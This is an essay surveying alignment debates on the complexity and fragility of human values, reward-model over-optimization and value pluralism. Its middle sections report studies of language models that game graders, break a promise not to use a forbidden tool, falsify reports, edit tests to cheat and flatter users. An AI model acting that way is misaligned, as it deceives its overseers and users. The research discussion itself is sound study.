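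This is right about how errors arise, but correction works only while the AI allows it. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Grace's essay, suggested that an AI might allow correction if it sufficiently understood and respected people's desire for control, because it would then ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. Turner thought this was consistent with Yudkowsky's original sentence, because people who can still steer the future through the AI remain the goal system that brings human morals to that future.

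### Fragility between people

Carlsmith's 2024 writings give the most careful definition of fragility. Value is fragile if, when two agents' values still differ slightly after each has reflected on them, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value by the other's. Carlsmith separates this from the claim that people who start with slightly different desires would end up with different values after reflection. Everyone might converge on the same values even if small differences between values would be ruinous.

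The main argument for fragility in this sense is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Among familiar options, those that score higher on a slightly wrong goal also tend to score higher on the true one. An extreme optimizer searches a much larger range, where the two scores may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong goal has about the same expected true value as one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and says its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

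The argument also depends on how good a random outcome is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the degree of a catastrophe by how far an AI pushes the world from baseline value towards orthogonal value. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the AI. Orthogonal value is what they get from a course of events that can be described very simply and has nothing to do with their preferences. If baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.99, while one that leaves it at 10 has pushed it nine-tenths of the way to orthogonal value.

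Marklund and colleagues expect orthogonal value to be far below baseline, because the present world suits people unusually well. People have spent centuries improving it, and they evolved to want things it already contained, such as oxygen. A world arranged without regard to people would probably lose most of these advantages. It would still be better for them than one arranged by an AI that wanted to hurt them, just as animals in a cleared rainforest are better off than animals people set out to torture. This supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of random futures, but it doesn't show that a slightly wrong goal leads to one.

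Carlsmith observes that extremal Goodhart, as stated, applies to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They often think alike and read the same blogs, but with enough power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would empty it. If every slight difference mattered this much, most people would find each other's ideal futures worthless, and people might be unable to trust even their own later selves with the future after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and expects that a great many people would create far better futures than an AI that makes paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to explain why extremal Goodhart doesn't make slight differences between people disastrous, and whether the same explanation might cover some AIs.

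This is a better version of Grace's point about neighbours. People live peacefully with small differences, which proves little because none of them has the power to rearrange the galaxies. But if we think most people would produce a decent future even with that power, some small differences must be harmless under extreme optimization.

Carlsmith gives several cases where an agent could do well, or at least have little to fear, in a future shaped by different values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip differs only slightly from one that wants as many as possible, and would be delighted by the future the other would create. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips or staples, because neither suffers. An AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small share of resources, and so have little reason to take the rest. It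 might also care a little about how things go by other people's standards, which could make a large difference to those people if their wants were modest and the AI knew how to help.

Carlsmith can't find a strong argument for another common view, that there is less danger if several agents share power. If the agents divide up the universe and each optimizes its own part, the result might be some paperclips, some staples and some thumbtacks, which is no better for humans than paperclips alone. Agents that bargain well might even merge their goals and act as one. It would help if one of them had human values, but the benefit would come from that agent's share, not from the number of agents. One commenter suggested that agents might value each other's autonomy and want everyone to control their own part of the future. That would protect human values wherever humans kept a part, but sharing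 power doesn't by itself give agents this preference.

### Did language models solve the specification problem?

Language models offered a way to test the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. He argued that this made alignment look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected. They had said it would be hard to write an explicit function that judges outcomes as an ordinary person would, but developers could soon get something close to that by asking a language model.

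Barnett argued that people can inspect and use GPT-4's judgments about human values, whereas an AI that merely understood people might keep quiet or lie. He was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the institute had expected AI to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into the AI's preferences. Hidden complexity made this harder because developers had to put in something large and detailed instead of a single bit.

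The older texts support part of each account. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) has no mind, so the story can't be about a machine that fails to understand, and *Value is Fragile* is about what a mind pursues. Both essays fit Yudkowsky's reply. But Barnett is right that the 2007 essay measures the wish by the judgments an ordinary person would make, which GPT-4 could come close to matching.

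Other passages that Barnett quotes treat stating the goal as a serious problem of its own. According to an Arbital page, the ideal would be a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value, which would probably solve the whole problem of value identification. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way to learn values and ensuring that the AI's choices were properly connected to the result.

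An essay by Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, helps explain why the two sides remember the argument differently. In his account, specification is hard because programmers must write the first goal before they have a machine that understands what they mean. The finished superintelligence will understand them perfectly, but it will still follow the goal they wrote. Someone from the institute later acknowledged that neither they nor Yudkowsky had predicted such capable language models so early. So Barnett is right that a difficulty the institute described has shrunk, but Yudkowsky is right that it also described another. The institute wrote in its technical agenda that an AI able to work out the intended goals must also "be deliberately constructed to pursue them".

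Participants disagreed about how much the change helps. One summed up Barnett's side by saying that developers now have a very short message that picks out roughly human values: call GPT and ask it what's good. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the AI itself.

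The exchange shows why success at judging outcomes doesn't refute complexity of value. The message is short only because the model receiving it is enormous. Another participant suggested that the useful measure is how long a description of the goal has to be, given what the AI already knows about the world. Human values could take a very long description from scratch but a short one for a machine that has read much of the internet. Yudkowsky's thesis already allowed for designs that learn values, and Barnett concludes that developers can learn little more from complexity than that they need such a design.

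His case is weaker on fragility. He first describes the problem as finding a function that people can optimize safely, but later accepts a solution that judges about as well as a human. A human judge may be reliable about ordinary outcomes but hopeless about the strangest of a trillion possible outcomes. Finding out whether a model's judgments are safe to optimize requires optimizing them.

### What happens when developers optimize a learned judge

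Developers already do this on a small scale. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To measure the effect, researchers often use a larger model as a "gold" judge in place of people and train a smaller proxy on its judgments. In experiments of this kind from 2023, the gold score first rose as optimization against the proxy increased, then stalled or fell.

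Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. A judge with 70 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on the results. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

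√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimized model may move from the original one. The formula fitted well, explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

More optimization helps when K is small, but once K exceeds log M, it brings no further gain and may do harm. More data raises the largest possible gain only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that gain by about 41 per cent. Doubling the gain available at a thousand comparisons would take a trillion, if the formula held that far.

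The theory behind the formula assumes, as Marklund and colleagues did for their bound, that knowing how good one answer is reveals nothing about any other. Other processes could produce the same curve, so the good fit doesn't prove that preferences are hard to compress. The gold judge is also a language model, so the result shows how slowly small networks learn a large one's preferences and is only indirect evidence about human values.

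It also shows why over-optimization in such experiments is usually mild. In the theoretical model, someone who chooses without information about quality still gets an average answer from the original language model, which is typically decent. If an AI that can rearrange the world chooses without regard to human values, the result might be close to Marklund and colleagues' orthogonal value, so the same failure of correlation can be catastrophic in that case.

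A proxy can even diverge from the true goal without doing any harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the model learned to sound more like a lawyer and its proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but its legal reasoning did not improve and its true score stayed close to zero.

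The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimization across several training methods, including some that use no separate reward model, and says that stronger optimization systematically pushes a model towards behaviour its evaluator can't assess. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a reason not to treat this as a law. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is the best one. Depending on the proxy's errors, more optimization can make the true score rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover.

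These studies support one part of the fragility claim, that a learned goal can look right and still fail under optimization pressure. They don't show the collapse to "almost nothing of worth" that Yudkowsky predicted, and could hardly have done so, since a bad proxy in these studies could at worst select a bad piece of text.

### Intended values or the grader's approval

During the argument over Barnett's essay, one participant asked how anyone could tell whether a language model merely predicts human preferences or has them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test a related question. Developers train models with graders, automated processes that score their outputs. A model that pursues what its developers intend and a model that pursues a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the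 intended behaviour. They will behave differently only if they believe that the two goals conflict.

The researchers, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ, with each favoring the style it was taught the grader prefers. Teaching a model only about the grader wouldn't have worked, because it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

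They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law grew between the earliest and latest stages. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

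The styles in these tests were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Anyone can ask for double quotation marks in one line, so the complexity of the users' wishes doesn't explain why the models sided with the grader. This part of the evidence is about which goal training produces, and it would be just as worrying if human values were simple.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent respectively. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

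The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well, and much less honest when it expected otherwise. It would have looked like the better model in an evaluation that rewarded honesty. Its goal matches the developers' intentions wherever the grader does and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Fragility requires this kind of error, because a goal that was only slightly wrong about everything would be safe. But the study doesn't measure how much value would be lost if a powerful AI pursued such a goal, so it can't settle whether Yudkowsky was right about that.

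Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another group's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In another, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The researchers also had to retrain each model to change its beliefs, and the retraining may have changed it in other ways.

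## What does pluralism say about AI that complexity leaves out?

If an AI's goal is inadequate, someone who accepts the complexity thesis will look for what the goal lacks, then write a longer specification or build a system that learns one from people. Strong pluralists think these remedies can't resolve every case. They hold that some conflicts between values have no correct weighting, so even a system that had learned everything about human values would face questions that this knowledge didn't settle. Not every pluralist goes this far, since there could be several basic values with correct weights.

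Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks an AI medical assistant whether she will live to see her daughter's wedding in a year. About one in ten patients in her condition survives that long. The assistant could give her this figure, or it could say, truthfully, that some people in her position do live that long, and then ask about the wedding. Giving the figure would be more honest but less kind.

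A crude goal would produce something worse than either. An assistant rewarded for keeping patients calm would promise her that she will be there, and one rewarded only for accuracy might read out a survival curve while she cried. On the complexity thesis, these goals fail because they omit too much. The best reply depends on whether she wants a number or reassurance, whether the family could still act on the answer, perhaps by bringing the wedding forward, and where tact becomes deceit, which nobody can define in a sentence. An assistant that had learned all this would know which reply to give, and one that was unsure should find out more.

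A strong pluralist would agree with nearly all of that. If the family can move the wedding, she needs the figure. But suppose the date is fixed, she has no other decision to make, and she has told her doctor both that she wants the truth and that she wants to keep hoping. Then, according to the strong pluralist, one reply may be neither better than the other nor equally good, and no further fact about her would settle the matter, so telling the assistant to gather more information wouldn't help.

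### Is there a weighting to learn?

The April 2026 version of *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, first appeared December 2025) uses this view in a sweeping argument against "static" specifications, meaning goals that stay fixed while a system optimizes for them. It combines Berlin's pluralism with Hume's point that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. It adds that a powerful AI changes the world it works in, until words in its goal, such as "consent", no longer mean what they did.

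Spizzirri starts from Berlin's view that values have no common measure and concludes that no single ranking of outcomes exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A designer who builds one anyway has to pick weights arbitrarily, let the system switch between rankings in a way that violates transitivity, or leave some values out. Better data would not help, because "there is no right weighting to know".

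Engineers can avoid the single function by scoring honesty and kindness separately. They discard a reply only if another reply beats it on one score and at least equals it on the other. The remaining replies form the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri considers this a real improvement, but one that only postpones the difficulty. The assistant still has to give the patient one reply, and choosing it from the frontier requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human ruling. Written principles don't resolve the difficulty either, since an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict. Rules about which principle takes priority are themselves values and can conflict too.

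Berlin's pluralism does not by itself imply that outcomes lack an overall ranking, because people can rank outcomes without a common unit. Spizzirri needs the stronger premise that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking at all. Spizzirri could have taken this premise from Williams or Chang, but the paper cites neither.

Even with that premise, the damage is limited, because in ordinary cases a utility function can preserve every true ranking and err only by adding false ones. An assistant built on such a function would choose correctly wherever there was a correct choice, and elsewhere would pick one of two replies, neither of which is worse. This is much milder than the failure Yudkowsky described, in which an optimizer destroys something its goal left out.

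A doctor also has to say something to the patient, and has only the same three ways of choosing. Spizzirri concedes that an AI with an "open" specification, one that keeps changing through contact with people, would still have to act. Its advantage is that it could settle each conflict in context and revise the result later, which is all that people manage. Spizzirri also sees merit in the objection that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution. Berlin's pluralism therefore gives designers a reason to keep an AI's trade-offs open to revision, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to specify trade-offs at all.

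A defender of utility functions can add that any consistent policy implies trade-offs, so designers might as well state them. For example, a frank reply might score 5 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and a gentle reply 3 and 5. An assistant might swap the frank draft for the gentle one, since neither is better. It might then swap the gentle draft for a slightly vaguer frank one that scores 4.9 and 3, since neither of those is better either. It would then have a worse reply than the one it started with.

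However, the assistant can avoid this just by refusing any draft worse than one it has already given up. Once it moved from the frank draft to the gentle one, it would stay there, and an observer could infer that it put kindness first. The observer would infer the opposite if the assistant had started with the gentle draft and moved to the frank one. These inferred weights describe what the assistant did, but they aren't evidence that either weighting was correct. Still, one assistant may talk to a million patients, so whichever habit it falls into becomes a policy for all of them without anyone having chosen it.

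### Who should make a hard choice?

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter written for a book on AI and morality, wants machines to recognize hard choices and then bring in a person. A choice is hard in her sense when the options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. She separates parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. In a hard choice, she says, the way the options relate to each other always forbids flipping a coin, which it does not do in the other three cases.

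In a talk in February 2025, Chang accused AI designers of two mistakes about value, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The first is to assume that a measurable proxy can track a value across a wide range of circumstances, as when a hiring program looks for CVs like those of current staff. Alignment researchers say much the same about proxy objectives. The second is to assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Correcting the first mistake would not correct the second, because a program that understood exactly what makes a good colleague could still face two candidates who were on a par.

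Chang wants a person involved in hard choices because she thinks people, unlike machines, can give themselves a new reason for an option by committing to it. In the talk's example, someone choosing between partners who are on a par makes Harry the best one by committing to him. A machine could predict the commitment, but if the person never made it, the machine's values would differ from the person's. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that fully autonomous robots lack this power. Chang now leads a publicly funded project, announced in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, to redesign how AI systems handle hard choices. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, she says that AI on its present course is certain to end up misaligned.

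That is more than the argument supports. If neither reply is better, a patient who got the frank one at random could not say that she should have got the other. She might object that the assistant left something important to chance. That objection would be serious if the choice were about a career or a marriage, where the commitment is hers to make. It has less force when the choice is about an assistant's wording, because the assistant can't wait for someone to make a commitment before it replies.

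Asking her can also remove one of the options. If an assistant offers her a choice between the honest answer and the kind one, it reveals that the news is bad. To avoid this, it would have to ask her at an earlier appointment, before there was any news, how much she wanted to know.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that human involvement is not enough in many settings, and that agents that optimize several objectives at once can't identify incommensurability. On the Pareto frontier, for example, each reply beats every other at something, whether the choice between them is hard or easy. A reply that scores 9 for honesty and 4.9 for kindness sits on the frontier beside one that scores 3 and 5, although almost anyone would choose the first. An assistant that called a doctor whenever the frontier held two replies would therefore call one constantly, even for easy choices.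 To tell the hard choices from the easy ones, it would need detailed knowledge of how people weigh values, which the complexity thesis says is very difficult to supply.

Some conflicts disappear when somebody thinks of a better option. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, imagines a care robot whose patient has severe cognitive impairment and is resisting essential treatment. Heavy sedation would keep everyone safe but undermine his dignity, and forcing him would damage his trust. The robot gives him minimal sedation, guides him without restraint and reassures him. Yaacov objects to systems that apply weights learned in advance, because deliberation can change how one understands a case, and the system would then be applying its old weights to a situation it has misdescribed. A good doctor might similarly tell the cancer patient that a year is unlikely and offer to help her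 plan for both possibilities, which is honest and fairly kind. Someone who accepts the complexity thesis would say that the specification had lacked this option. Finding it removes one hard choice but doesn't show that no others remain.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where an agent doesn't yet know something it could learn, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists and the specification is therefore incomplete. They think researchers who try to learn people's exact preferences treat every gap as uncertainty. For indeterminacy, they recommend deliberating with everyone the system affects and giving people ways to object later. Before switching the assistant on, a hospital following this advice would discuss with patients, families and nurses how the assistant should handle a bad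 prognosis. It would then treat complaints as evidence that the specification needed changing.

Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that Chang developed her idea for a single agent and that they are reinterpreting it for many stakeholders. This changes the problem. Suppose half the patients think the frank reply is clearly better and half think the gentle one is. None of them faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, but the hospital does in Dobbe and colleagues' sense. If instead every patient is torn, the patients don't disagree with one another, but the hospital still doesn't know what to do. In either case, deliberation is a good way to reach a policy that people will accept. But its usefulness is not evidence that values are on a par, since people who disagree need to deliberate even if one side is right.

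### Learning from an incomplete list

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, expects trouble earlier, while a system is still learning what people value. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a language model could fill gaps and correct errors in its training data by working out what fits. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single cross, which is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square. If someone deletes the fact that the cross isn't in the right-hand column, a reader can still work it out from the other facts.

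Queloz draws on the pluralists to argue that truths about value do not support each other in this way. A model that learns that honesty should take priority with one patient can't infer from that what should take priority with the next. He also takes up Williams's point that conflicting obligations, unlike conflicting beliefs, need not involve a mistake. Developers who filter moral training data for consistency could therefore remove conflicts the model needs to learn.

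This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that factual reasoning, unlike value, has a simple core. Both writers conclude that a system can't generalize to unfamiliar moral cases as it can to unfamiliar physical ones. Queloz also quotes a 1978 essay in which David Wiggins and Williams contrast science, where theorists hope to deduce everything from a few principles, with moral philosophy, where there is "no question of a secret axiological ordering principle". So Williams denied that value has a simple core decades before Yudkowsky. But in the passage Queloz quotes, Wiggins and Williams don't consider how long a full description of human concerns would be, or what an optimizer would do with an incomplete one.

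Yudkowsky holds that an AI built to pursue everything on a complete list of human values would have the right goal. Queloz argues that even if a model identified every consideration bearing on a decision, someone would still have to judge which mattered most, and that this judgment belongs to the person who has to act.

Queloz's example is Kaleido, a system that Sorensen and colleagues trained on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. Given a case of lying to protect a friend's feelings, it lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being and scores the relevance of each. But GPT-4 generated the training data, so each score reflects how likely GPT-4 would be to mention that consideration. Queloz argues that even a perfect prediction of what a user finds relevant would not make her decision for her, because only she can decide whether to act on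 those considerations once she knows which choice they support.

Queloz's case for missing connections is stronger than his case for inconsistency. "Honesty favours the frank reply" and "kindness favours the gentle reply" can both be true, so an account of all the reasons could be consistent. It would still lack the redundancy of the grid, but that is Yudkowsky's point about independent facts. Advice in familiar cases can also be good without that redundancy. Queloz himself cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's practical advice as more moral and trustworthy than that of a professional ethicist in *The New York Times*.

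His argument about who must decide applies to advice more than to action. It explains why the patient has to decide for herself whether to stop treatment, but it gives little guidance on what the assistant should say to her next.

### One torn person or a divided public

The "pluralist turn" that Smart and colleagues found in alignment papers is mostly about a different kind of conflict, between people who hold different views. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues set out three common versions of what researchers call pluralistic alignment. An "Overton" system gives answers that span the reasonable views on a question. A "steerable" system can take on whatever outlook a user selects. A "distributional" system gives each view in proportion to the share of a population that holds it.

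All three are designed for people who disagree with each other. Suppose a distributional assistant gives the frank reply half the time because the public is evenly split. That split could mean that half the people want frankness and half want gentleness, or that everyone is torn between the two. The assistant would behave identically in both cases, but learning who wants what would let it satisfy everybody in the first case and achieve nothing in the second.

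*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, unequal information, and the number and variety of people whose interests are at stake. Pluralistic alignment addresses the third. But Berlin's conflict between justice and mercy would remain even if the AI served only one person, who knew everything it was doing.

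Some recent papers cite the pluralists on disagreement between people, which was not their main concern. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, appeal to Berlin and Williams but describe pluralism as a concern with what happens when reasonable people disagree. They argue that a model can represent every view across its users and still agree with whoever is talking to it. They want it instead to acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, both moved towards the user's opinion on contested questions and scored poorly on revising for principled reasons. The advice about pointing out conflicts would also suit a single person whose values conflict. An assistant could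 tell the patient that her wish for the truth conflicts with her wish to keep hoping.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) cites Berlin and Chang on values that do not fit on a single scale, then turns to political authority. Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces diverse answers, from procedural pluralism, in which the people it affects can contest its categories and how it combines their judgments. In one project, participants chose six criteria for good public spaces, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The resulting dataset contained 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. For each pair, the researchers used majority voting to combine judgments on several criteria into a single preference.

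The trained model did better than the original, but people comparing two images still often answered neutral. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer might mean a balanced trade-off or too little visual evidence, among other things. Some neutral answers may therefore reflect conflicts within one person, which are lost when the training method requires a winner. Researchers could look for these conflicts with a small-improvement test, in which they slightly improve one image and ask again. Anyone who noticed the improvement and still answered neutral probably hadn't found the original two images exactly equal.

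### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky faced conflicts of both kinds three years before the first essays on complexity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should start by acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

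This assumes much less than the final harmony Berlin rejected, though it can sound similar. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would leave options open where they didn't. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to discover, and concluded that people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". Chang could accept that statement unchanged. Yudkowsky was also content for the process to have several possible end points, as long as each was a good place to live.

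The proposal assumes enough agreement for the AI to do something useful. Berlin might have accepted this assumption, since he expected people everywhere to agree about the worst evils, and Yudkowsky required less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. But leaving options open is also a choice, and it can do harm. If people agreed that poverty was terrible but not on how much liberty to give up to end it, an AI that waited for them to decide would leave the poor in poverty.

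Berlin would have had more trouble with how the proposal treats people with conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for inconsistency and for cases where a person would be unhappy either way, as when someone doesn't want a banana they have but complains when they don't have one. Muddled wishes count for less, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. By this definition, a citizen who cares about both liberty and equality, and would regret losing either, looks muddled, while a fanatic who cares only about equality does not. Berlin would have said the citizen understood the situation better. Later in the essay Yudkowsky makes these rules optional, which weakens the objection, but any version of the proposal has to decide how much a torn person's wishes count.

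On Chang's account, if a freer future and a more equal one are on a par, neither is better until people have committed to it. Prediction therefore raises another problem, because an AI that was 99 per cent sure people would eventually choose the freer future could treat it as what they want before they had committed to it.

Berlin had also warned against rulers who coerce people in the name of what their "real" selves want. Yudkowsky shared this worry about human beings. He thought nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good". He held a genie to a different standard, since one that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would not be helping. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome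 and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not change the outcome. If that outcome traded liberty for equality, the Judge would have to make the hard choice for the whole species.
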